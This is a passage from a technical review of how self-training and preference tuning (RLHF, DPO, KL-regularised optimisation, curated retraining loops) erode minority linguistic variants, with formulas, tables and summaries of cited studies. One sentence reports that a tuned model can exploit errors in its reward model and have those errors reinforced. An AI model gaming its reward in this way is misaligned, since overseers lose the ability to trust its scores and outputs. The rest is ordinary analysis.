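In LLaMA-2's output, the exponent α fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which Guo, Wu and Yiu interpret as a narrowing of the distribution. But a lower exponent means that word frequencies are more even. The distribution did narrow in that the number of different words fell from about 28,400 to 14,200. Even so, if the frequencies followed the fitted curves exactly, the most common word's share would fall from about 13% to 4%, and the entropy of a randomly chosen word would rise from 9.4 to 11.7 bits.

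Both models date from 2023, neither went through preference tuning, and no human text entered the loop after the first generation. The results therefore apply to base models that learn only from each other. This setup is useful for isolating a learning bias but very different from how developers make a chatbot.

### Rare forms or complex ones?

Liu (2026) argues in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* that a form's complexity predicts its decline better than its rarity does. The experiment used five smaller models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and three Pythia models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion weights. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts and then trained on them. Unlike in the LLaMA-2 experiment, training continued from the previous round's weights, so changes could build up in the weights as well as in the text.

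Liu gave each of 17 features a depth from 0 to 3, by how many nested grammatical relations it needs. The table shows how some of these features changed in GPT-2 between generations 0 and 10.

| Feature | Depth | Change in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as *however* and *moreover* | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges such as *perhaps* | 0 | +44% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +80% |
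| Irregular past tense | 2 | −52% |
| Passive voice | 2 | −56% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Subjunctive | 3 | −53% |

At the same time, words and the chains of grammatical relations in each sentence became longer. A researcher who looked only at these general measures of complexity would conclude that the language was getting richer.

Across all five models, the rate of decline correlated more strongly with depth (0.54) than with frequency (0.23). In a control run, GPT-2 trained on fresh human text in every round, and the correlation with depth was only 0.04, so fine-tuning in itself does not seem to cause the pattern. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation in the main experiment was 0.37, too weak to rule out chance with 17 features. Three shorter runs with different random seeds gave correlations of only 0.09 to 0.18.

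Some individual features are also doubtful. All 32 prompts began declarative sentences, which discourages questions from the start. The program counted words ending in *-ed* as regular past tenses, including some that were not verbs. Liu places the irregular past at depth 2 because irregular verbs tended to appear in embedded clauses, although *went* is no more complex than *walked*. The contrast between the two past tenses, which resembles the LLaMA-2 result, did not hold reliably across the five models. In Pythia-1.4B, irregular past tenses became 18% more common. A text can also contain more regular past tenses because of its topic, for example if it is about walking rather than going.

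Liu ran the comparison that most clearly separates learning from decoding. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.9, nucleus sampling and a penalty on repeated words. In a shorter test, GPT-2 sampled from its full distribution for five generations. Features at depth 0 fell by about 11% on average, whereas they had risen in the main experiment, and those at depth 2 fell by 26.5%. The spread of connectives and hedges thus seems to depend on the altered decoding. Part of the decline in complex sentences occurs without it, so the likelier cause of that part is learning, or errors that build up in the weights.

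The two training studies differ on the effect of frequency. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, constructions that were more common at the start lasted longer, with a correlation of 0.73. Passives were among the most durable constructions in that experiment, while GPT-2 lost more than half of them. Differences in model size or in how the weights carried over might explain this. The measures also differ, since Liu's program detected only about a third of passives. Rare constructions in English also tend to be complex, so neither study fully separates the effect of rarity from that of complexity. A cleaner test would use two equally complex forms, such as *sofa* and *couch*, in a known mixture and with plain sampling.

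### A word order that reached 99.8%

In *The Min-Max theory of language behavior*, Ring (2026) tracked two competing forms from a known starting mixture and reports the most complete regularization of any of these chains. After a neutral opening phrase, GPT-2 initially gave a 92% probability to putting the subject before the verb and 8% to the reverse. The reverse order fell below 1% by the fifth generation, and by the tenth the subject came first 99.8% of the time.

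GPT-2's learning may not have produced this. Ring describes the handover between generations as proportional, so if a model favours one order 92% of the time, that order makes up 92% of the next training text. A learner that reproduced its input exactly would keep the split at 92/8 indefinitely, so something other than the handover must have pushed it further. It could have been GPT-2's existing preference for English word order, entering again in each round, or the formula for updating the shares.

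The same paper models language change with a replicator equation, which biologists use for competition between types:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(W₁ − W₂)

Here x is the share of the subject-first order, and W₁ and W₂ are the advantages of the two orders. If one order has a constant advantage, however small, its share rises towards 100%. A program that used this rule to pass the shares from one generation to the next would regularize whatever the network had learned. But the published figures do not quite fit the simplest version of the rule. A constant advantage that took the majority order from 92% in generation 1 to 99.8% in generation 10 would leave the minority order at about 1.6% in generation 5, not below 1% as published. Ring does not give the exact update step, so the chain is poor evidence about how a language model learns.

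Ring's other chains used small networks that started each generation from random weights, with no knowledge of English, and learned an artificial language. These chains stayed between 49% and 52% subject-first for four or five generations. The shifts of a point or two within that range are far smaller than any in the GPT-2 chain, and they fit better with networks that have almost no bias toward either word order than with the sudden changes of grammar Ring takes them to be. All of these chains were close to an even split in the first generation, so neither order was a minority variant that the networks could have dropped.

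## What one round of preference tuning does to minority variants

The LLaMA-2 and Mistral models that trained on their own output for ten generations had never gone through preference tuning. In theory, a single round of it can turn a mild preference for *sofa* into almost exclusive use of the word, or make *couch* the usual word if raters prefer it. The most detailed evidence on real models comes from the Olmo 3 family, where most of the measured loss of variety happened before preference tuning, while the models were learning to imitate other models' answers.

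### How comparisons become scores

A rater who chooses between two answers gives neither of them a score, but a reward model has to produce one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the usual solution, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

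P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If a share p of raters choose A, that difference is

r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose that two answers are identical except that one says *sofa* and the other *couch*. If raters split evenly, the rewards are equal. If 70% choose *sofa*, its reward is higher by 0.85. The figure is the same whether 70% of raters always choose *sofa* or every rater chooses it 70% of the time, so the score does not show whether a loyal minority exists.

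### The best model that training could produce

RLHF looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving far from the reference model. It maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

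KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. A small beta (β) weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The best possible trade-off has a simple form:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Putting π\* into the formula for the divergence and rearranging leads to

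average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Training maximizes the left side. On the right, training can change only the last term, which is smallest when π equals π\*. DPO has the same optimum.

When we compare just two answers, Z cancels. If the rewards follow the Bradley–Terry model, the new odds of A against B are

(reference odds) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

### From 70% of raters to nearly every answer

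Suppose a reference model uses *sofa* and *couch* equally often, and 70% of raters prefer *sofa*. With a beta of 1, the tuned model uses the words 70:30, matching the raters. With a beta of 0.1, the odds of *sofa* become (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1.

The smaller value is closer to normal practice. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose a beta between 0.01 and 0.1. They prove that the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) p^(1/β), so these settings raise the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, an 80% preference becomes 99.9999% of the output at a beta of 0.1.

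The next table applies the formula to a reference model that writes *couch* 10% of the time.

| Raters who prefer *couch* | Share of *couch* at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20.6% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 51% | 10.4% | 14.2% | 86% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 49% | 9.6% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 0.002% | almost 0% |

Raters can prefer a word that is rare in text. If 70% of them prefer *couch* to *sofa*, preference tuning at a beta of 0.1 nearly eliminates *sofa*, even though it was the majority word before tuning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two answers become equally likely when beta equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log probabilities under the reference model. Here that beta is 0.85/2.2, or 0.39. Below it, *couch* is more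 common after tuning, and above it, *sofa* remains more common.

The penalty does little to protect a rare word that raters dislike. By Dymetman's formulas, the penalty for removing a set of answers entirely is −log(A), where A is the share that the remaining answers had in the reference model. This is −log(0.9), or 0.11, for dropping *couch* and −log(0.1), or 2.3, for dropping *sofa*, before multiplying by beta. At a beta of 0.1, a model that stops writing *couch* incurs a penalty of about 0.01, but gains about 0.08 in average reward if 70% of raters prefer *sofa*.

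These calculations assume that rewards stay on the Bradley–Terry scale. Xiao and colleagues point out that only the ratio of reward to beta affects the result, so a developer who halves every reward in effect doubles beta. Two projects that both report a beta of 0.1 may apply quite different amounts of pressure.

Raters also seldom see two answers that differ in a single word. The reward model must estimate the value of *sofa* from pairs that also differ in accuracy, length and tone, and those differences usually decide which answer wins. But once the reward model scores *sofa* slightly higher, the formula applies to every pair of answers that are otherwise the same, so *couch* still becomes less likely.

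### When raters have no preference

If raters are exactly indifferent, the rewards are equal and the exponential factor is 1. The tuned model then uses *sofa* and *couch* in the same proportions as the reference model, whatever the value of beta. *Couch* can disappear only if the rewards differ or training falls short of the optimum.

Slocum and colleagues seem to suggest otherwise. They write that someone without a strong preference between two synonyms would produce fairly even comparisons, but the optimal model would still choose one of the words nearly all the time. Their formula supports this for a near tie if beta is small enough, but not for an exact tie. A 51:49 preference turns an even mixture into about 60:40 at a beta of 0.1 and 98:2 at 0.01. Xiao and colleagues show that without any penalty, the best strategy is always to give the answer that 51% of raters prefer.

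Near ties easily arise by chance. If a hundred indifferent raters each choose between *sofa* and *couch*, the result will typically be about five votes away from 50:50. If the reward model fits a 55:45 result exactly, tuning with a beta of 0.1 multiplies the winning word's odds by 7.4. Starting from 10%, *couch* would fall to 1.5% if *sofa* won and rise to 45% if *couch* won.

Slocum and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably random. Randomness in individual choices makes preferences look weaker than they are, which protects the less popular word. Randomness in the final count has the opposite effect, creating apparent preferences that nobody has. Like drift, it favours neither word in advance, so developers who collected separate sets of comparisons would sometimes lose *couch* and sometimes *sofa*.

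### A liking for familiar wording

Raters who like familiar wording would put *couch* at a disadvantage every time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They found that people's ratings favoured text that a base model considers more probable, even between answers that were equally correct. They describe the bias as an extra term in the reward:

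r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The first term is the quality of the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. The optimum then becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) e^(r_true(y)/β)

If *sofa* and *couch* are equally good, tuning raises their original odds to the power 1 + α/β. This has the same effect on the pair as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β), except that the change is in the weights, so a user cannot undo it by choosing a different setting.

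Even a very weak bias can nearly eliminate the minority variant. With an α of 0.1 and a 90/10 mixture, only about 55% of raters would choose *sofa*, which a developer could easily mistake for indifference. Yet tuning at a beta of 0.1 raises the odds of *sofa* from 9:1 to 81:1, and *couch* falls to 1.2%. At a beta of 0.01, *couch* appears about once in 31 billion choices.

Typicality bias always favours the common word over the rare one, whereas ordinary preferences can favour either. Because mostly the same words are common in every large collection of English text, the bias would also push separately developed models in the same direction. In the human chains, however, the rarer plural marker sometimes took over. The ratings are of whole answers, so it is uncertain how strongly the bias affects a choice between two everyday synonyms.

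### "Designed to mode collapse"

At a beta of 1, a tuned model matches its raters' preferences only if the reference model used the variants equally often. If half of the raters prefer *couch* but the reference model writes it 10% of the time, the tuned model also writes it 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias, because it remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the tuned model almost never gives an answer because the reference model gave it almost no probability, even if many people prefer it.

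To see how often this might happen, they generated two answers to each of many prompts with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually assigned one answer an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are part of the reason, since an answer's probability is the product of one probability per token.

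Two answers that differ only in *sofa* and *couch* would not be so far apart in probability, but a long passage in a minority dialect could be far less probable than its majority-dialect equivalent. If the passage contained twenty independent choices, and the minority form had a 10% chance each time, the reference model would give that combination a probability of 1 in 10^20. Speakers do not make such choices independently, and a model that has learned which forms go together would give the passage a much higher probability. Even so, a dialect is more vulnerable to preference collapse than a single word.

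GX-Chen and colleagues go further and argue that common settings specify a single peak, so a narrow model is the correct solution to the problem developers have set. They describe two ways this can happen. In one, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. With a beta of 0.001, which they call commonly used, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than its rival's becomes about 10^43 times as likely.

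In the other case, two answers have equal rewards but very different probabilities under the reference model. This is typical of training on checkable tasks, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. The optimum keeps the original ratio between correct answers, so the rarer one stays rare. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in a summary of the same paper, describe collapse as the natural result of matching the optimum correctly.

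However, their definition of variety is demanding. They count a distribution as multimodal (having several peaks) only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. A model that writes *couch* 10% of the time before and after training could fail this test because training didn't make the minority variant more common, even though the model hasn't lost it.

At the ideal optimum, any answer that is possible under the reference model remains possible after tuning, because an exponential is always positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a KL penalty and a bonus for unpredictability, partly to keep its models from collapsing. The fact that the probability never reaches zero is a further objection to the claim that tuning erases minority variants, but it offers *couch* little practical protection. If 30% of raters prefer *couch* and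 beta is 0.1, the word appears about once in 43,000 choices. At a top-p of 0.95 it would never appear.

### Why real training can lose more than the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues came close to testing indifference between variants. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to output 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. The optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. With the standard method, across a range of betas and random seeds, all but one of the runs ended up giving only a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

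Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model learns from the answers it happens to give, so a more common answer receives more reinforcement than a rare one with the same reward. For two equally rewarded answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their equation reduces to

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = a (p₁ − p₂)

where a is the amount by which the answers' reward exceeds the model's current average. If every possible answer earned the same, a would be zero and the mixture would not change. As long as the model still gives some worse answers, the more common of the two good ones pulls further ahead.

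Suppose half of a model's answers are faulty and get no reward, while the good ones use *sofa* nine times in ten and *couch* otherwise. If the faulty answers are treated as a single outcome, the equation predicts that by the time they fall to 1% of the output, *couch* will account for about 1.2% of the good answers, down from 10%, even though no rater or checker ever preferred *sofa*. The equation leaves out the KL penalty, which would pull the mixture back towards its original proportions, but only weakly if beta is small.

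Dymetman uses a toy model to examine a different obstacle, that a network may be unable to represent the ideal optimum. The model generates sequences of three symbols, which are rewarded if the first and last symbols match. It generates each symbol based only on the one before, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the third. Nine sequences earn the reward, and the ideal optimum would include all of them. At a beta of 0.2, 97% of the trained model's output consisted of the three sequences that repeat one symbol. At 0.1, a single sequence made up 97% of the output.

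Because that model could track only one previous symbol, it had few good alternatives to losing variety. The version closest to the ideal mixture, by one standard measure, earned the reward only 39% of the time. Large language models can track far more, so this limit should reduce their variety less. But Dymetman also found that a version with enough memory to represent the ideal mixture still collapsed at small betas when training began from the base model.

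The penalty's effect also depends on how programmers implement it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common implementations do not follow the gradient of the textbook formula. One of them has no effect on average, so a developer who uses it is training almost without a penalty. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, also departs from the formula. The older practice of reducing the reward by the simplest estimate of the divergence is correct, as long as the model trains on its own fresh output.

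According to GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO may in effect penalize KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is the usual penalty with the two models swapped. This version gives a much larger penalty to a model that almost never writes something the reference model often writes. If the reference model used *sofa* and *couch* equally, 70% of raters favoured *sofa*, and beta were 0.1, their formula for the optimum would give *couch* a 5.6% share, compared with 0.02% under the usual penalty. The 4,800 to 1 ratio therefore depends on a detail of the code as well as on people's preferences.

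### Comparing tuned and untuned models

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduced diversity both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. Later work attributed the loss to different training stages: DPO for stories, the reward stage for other creative tasks, and supervised fine-tuning for reasoning.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, asked whether a model can stand in for a varied group of people. In one task, people had been shown words such as *chalk* and had twice chosen, for each word, which of 88 colours they most associated with it. The repeated choices let the researchers separate disagreement between people from each person's own inconsistency. They used different prompts and temperatures to make ten open models simulate groups of people.

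In the first task, none of the models showed as much variation between individuals as the human group. Versions tuned on human or AI preferences varied about as much as their untuned counterparts or less, except for the Gemma models when temperature was the source of variation. In a second task, judging which animals or politicians are most alike, only a few models reached the human level, and none of those had been preference-tuned.

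These results fit the theory, but the models compared differ in more than preference tuning. Some of the untuned models were base models, which also lacked the tuned models' other fine-tuning. Also, colour associations are meanings rather than variants.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The Allen Institute released a checkpoint of Olmo 3 after every stage of post-training, so researchers can see when variety disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion weights, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, computer code and stories. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt. Their main measure was the average distance between the embeddings of those answers, which reflects differences in meaning.

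The models belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO. The table gives each stage's average effect in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
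|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think models' sharper drop in variety to this narrower range of sources. To rule out the written reasoning itself as the cause, they had the Think models answer without it. Accuracy fell on difficult tasks, but the answers were no more varied overall.

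The two lines are not independent, because fine-tuning for Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model. Instruct's 38-point loss is therefore a net figure. The first round of fine-tuning removed 62 points and the second, on broader data, restored some of them, so fine-tuning can evidently add variety as well as remove it.

The RL-Zero models also improved less, so their 93% does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless, either. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, and a judging model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, but were much more alike.

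### Meaning narrowed while wording did not

Karouzos and colleagues also counted distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length. This measure of variety in wording mostly stayed level or rose as the models' outputs became more similar in meaning. In the Think line's stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The earlier self-training loops on summaries and stories showed the opposite pattern, with a stable range of meanings and fewer distinct word sequences. The figures for Olmo 3 are therefore weak evidence that post-training removes minority variants. The two measures also diverged when GX-Chen and colleagues tuned Qwen3-1.7B on everyday chat requests with a reward model. Under two standard algorithms, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.41 to about 0.5, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

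A model can use a larger vocabulary overall and still drop one word, so a rise in distinct sequences does not prove that *couch* survived. Part of the rise in the Olmo stories may come from less repetition, because all of the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures.

The study's sampling settings would have removed a 10% variant even from the base model's output. A temperature of 0.6 lowers the share of *couch* from 10% to about 2.5%, and a top-p of 0.95 then excludes it.

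### Fewer mistakes or fewer right answers

Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives more uniform answers. To separate this from the loss of valid answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers to a prompt and among only the correct ones. If post-training only removed errors, diversity among correct answers would not change, so any fall there means that valid alternatives were lost.

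| Task | Share of the fall in diversity that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

*Sofa* and *couch* are both correct, so only the loss of variety among correct answers matters for minority variants. The high figure for instructions suggests that much of the narrowing there was unrelated to accuracy. Such a task may require a text with a certain number of words or paragraphs, and many different texts would qualify.

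The base model gave about 1.7 distinct correct answers per prompt, counting near-identical answers as one. On most of the six tasks, the Think and Instruct models gave between 1.3 and 1.6. The drop is modest because the base model's correct answers were already similar. Correct answers can't be separated out in this way for stories and questions about values, where variety matters most, because no checker can determine which answers are correct.

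### Preferences or fine-tuning data?

In the Instruct line, fine-tuning accounts for more than half of the 66 points lost, and DPO for 23, or about a third. In the Think line, DPO removed only four points, and reinforcement learning then added four. On this evidence, the data a model imitates in fine-tuning matter more than the preferences it is trained on afterward.

But the order of the stages affects these shares. When DPO began, the Think model had 38% of its original diversity left, and DPO removed about a tenth of that. The Instruct model had 62% left, and DPO removed more than a third of it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO did less to Think because fine-tuning had left little to remove. DPO might have removed a larger share of the total if it had come first, but none of the 13 models went straight from the base model to DPO.

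The fine-tuning stage isn't free of preferences either. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through reinforcement learning before it became a teacher, and OpenAI had trained its GPT-4 models with RLHF. If that tuning had already narrowed the teachers' answers, a student that copied them would also give narrower answers, and the loss would appear in the table as an effect of fine-tuning. The DPO data also blur the distinction between the two stages, since GPT models, not people, judged some of the pairs for Instruct.

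A reasonable estimate is therefore that the preference stage itself removed about a third of one model's range of meanings, though preferences as a whole could have removed more. There is no equivalent figure for competing words or constructions. Researchers could test this directly by using the released checkpoints to track the share of *couch* from the base model through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

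## Repeated rounds of preference selection

A slight preference among raters can nearly eliminate a variant if each round of tuning builds on the last. If 52% of raters prefer *sofa* and 48% prefer *couch*, one round of preference tuning at a beta of 0.1 reduces *couch* from 10% of the output to about 4.8%. After five rounds, its share is about 0.2% if each tuned model becomes the next reference model, but still about 4.8% if every round restarts from the same human-trained base.

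### Draw several, keep one, retrain

Selection can also build up without any preference-tuning algorithm. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users choose which one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures go into JourneyDB, a dataset on which developers can train new models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe this kind of loop in three steps:

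1. The current model draws K outputs for the same request.
2. A person keeps one. The chance of keeping output x is e^(r(x)) divided by the sum of e^r over all K outputs, where r is the reward. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The next model trains only on the outputs that people kept.

Nobody has to calculate a reward, and the next model never sees the rejected outputs. Each round multiplies the probability of every output by a factor H:

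p_new(x) = p_old(x) × H(x)

H(x) = average of K e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals)

The average is over all the rivals the current model might draw. H is above 1 for outputs that win more often than chance and below 1 for the rest, and it cannot exceed K. A larger K therefore allows stronger selection. The table applies the formula to answers that differ only in whether they use *sofa* or *couch*, with a 52/48 preference and *couch* starting at 10%.

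| Outputs to choose from | Share of *couch* after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| Very many | 9.3% | 4.8% |

With very many outputs, H(x) becomes e^(r(x)) divided by the average of e^r, so after t rounds the probability of each output is proportional to

p_0(x) e^(t r(x))

where p_0 is the first model. This is the optimum of RLHF with a beta of 1/t. Ten rounds of people simply keeping what they like have the same effect as one RLHF run at a beta of 0.1, which is why the last figure in the table matches the 4.8% from a single round of tuning.

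Ferbach and colleagues prove two results about the long run. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) × variance of e^r / e^(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward that the first model can reach. The average therefore keeps rising until all the remaining outputs have the same reward. The second result, which requires the first model to give the best outputs some probability, identifies what remains. The loop converges to the first model's own distribution, restricted to its highest-reward outputs and rescaled to add up to one.

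If answers with *sofa* and answers with *couch* have the same reward, H is the same for both and their ratio never changes. *Couch* would still make up 10% of the best answers after every worse answer had disappeared. But any difference in reward eventually eliminates the word with the lower reward. With very many outputs to choose from, the odds of *couch* halve about every nine rounds if the preference for *sofa* is 52/48, and about every 173 rounds if it is 50.1/49.9.

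These results assume that each model reproduces the kept outputs perfectly and that samples are unlimited. With finite samples, the frequencies of equally rewarded words would still drift by chance.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, according to a separate classifier, aeroplanes came to dominate the pictures within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the shares of the classes became increasingly unequal, evidently because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A reward for fluent writing could favour *sofa* in the same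 way if the scoring model rated the more common word as more fluent.

When two thirds of the training pictures in each round were real photographs, the classes in the confidence experiment stayed about equally common and the average reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues can also bound how far a model trained on such a mix moves from the real data, but only if the real share exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of pictures to choose from. With four pictures, the real share must exceed three quarters.

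### Where each round starts

If the reference model is always the latest tuned model, the KL penalty never counts the total distance from the human-trained base. Each round multiplies the odds of *couch* by the same factor, so after t rounds they are

(original odds) × (48/52)^(t/β)

Five rounds at a beta of 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one round at 0.02.

The table compares this loop with three others. In two of them, a model also trains on text after each round of tuning. All the figures are for models that learn perfectly and generate text at a temperature of 1, with raters whose preferences never change.

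| What happens between rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tuned model becomes the next reference | 4.8% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| Each round restarts from the same base | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| A model trains on 90% tuned output and 10% human text, and becomes the next reference | 5.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| A model trains on the human text and all tuned output so far, in equal batches, and becomes the next reference | 7.4% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

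With 10% human text, *couch* settles near 1.7%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for where such a loop settles when preferences are fixed, and it produces the same figure. With 50% human text, *couch* would settle at about 6.5%.

Human text also sets a minimum for how often a variant appears in the training text, whatever raters prefer. If a tenth of that text comes from people who write *couch* 10% of the time, its share is at least 1%. But the public usually sees a model that has just been tuned, and in the 10% loop that model writes *couch* only about 0.8% of the time.

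Keeping all earlier text slows the decline without stopping it. In the long run, the share of *couch* halves each time the number of rounds is multiplied by about three and a half. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for data that follow a bell curve. If each round keeps only the samples closest to some ideal, variety shrinks to zero even though the original data stay in the pool. As with *couch*, it shrinks as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then slowly. The proof assumes that the data start close enough to a single ideal, so it does not cover a population with several favourites.

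Developers differ in where they start each round. In the single round that *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes, tuning starts from a supervised fine-tuned model. A developer who returned to that model every time would be following the second loop in the table. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports long reinforcement learning runs in which the penalty for diverging from the reference model came to dominate and the model almost stopped improving, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model. Changes can therefore compound while a single model is being trained, between one release and the next.

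A compromise is to use an average of past models as the reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) compares these methods over three rounds, scoring answers by how often they beat those of GPT-4.1-nano. With ordinary repeated DPO, the score peaked at 28.7 in the second round and fell to 23.4 in the third. The third-round score was 31.6 with a simple average of earlier models and 38.8 with a weighted average. These scores do not measure variety. But if averaging the models also averaged their log odds for the two words, which is only roughly true, *couch* would be at about 1.8% after five rounds instead of 0.2%.

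Reusing the same comparisons in every round also amplifies accidental preferences more than collecting new ones. At a beta of 0.1, an accidental 55:45 vote among indifferent raters multiplies the winning word's odds by 7.4 in one round, and by about 23,000 if the developer uses the same votes for five rounds. With 100 new votes each round, the accidents partly cancel out, and the odds would typically change by a factor of about 90 after five rounds, in favor of either word.

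New comparisons may not correct a mistake if the tuned model supplies the answers that people compare. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a model can exploit errors in its reward model, and that feedback on the resulting answers then reinforces those errors. The paper deals with poor answers that get high scores, but a word the model rarely uses would have a related problem. If a model choosing between *couch* and *sofa* picks *couch* 10% of the time, about 1,800 of 10,000 random pairs of answers will set one word against the other. If it picks *couch* 0.2% of the time, only about 40 will, so the next reward model has little evidence about which word people prefer.

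### Selection has a direction

Reward differs from the other influences on *couch* because the direction of its effect does not depend on which word is more common. This is easiest to see in the log odds of *sofa*, the logarithm of how often a model writes *sofa* divided by how often it writes *couch*.

| Process | Effect of one round on the log odds | Which word gains |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Adds a random amount, smaller in larger samples | Either |
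| Decoding at a temperature T below 1 | Multiplies them by 1/T | The more common one |
| A learner's prior (for samplers) | Moves them, on average, towards what the learner expects | Whichever is rarer than the learner expects |
| Reward, with each model as the next reference | Adds the difference in reward divided by beta | The one with the higher reward |

If 52% of raters preferred *couch*, its share would rise from 10% to 55% in three rounds and 86% in five, making *sofa* the minority variant. Low-temperature decoding could not produce that reversal. A learner's prior could, but giving each learner more data weakens the prior's influence, whereas it does not weaken a preference for one word.

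Researchers could use these differences to identify why a variant was lost. They could start one loop with 90% *sofa* and 10% *couch*, and another with the proportions reversed. Reward would favour the same word in both loops, while decoding would favour whichever word began in the majority. A learner's prior would bring the two loops towards the same mixture, and drift would give results that varied from run to run.

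A fixed preference would also push every chain the same way, unlike in the human chains that learned *fip* and *tay*.

In a self-rewarding loop, where a model judges its own answers, reward can lose its independence from frequency. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is its log probability under the current model, which also serves as the reference. The odds of *sofa* then rise from R to

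R^(1 + 1/β)

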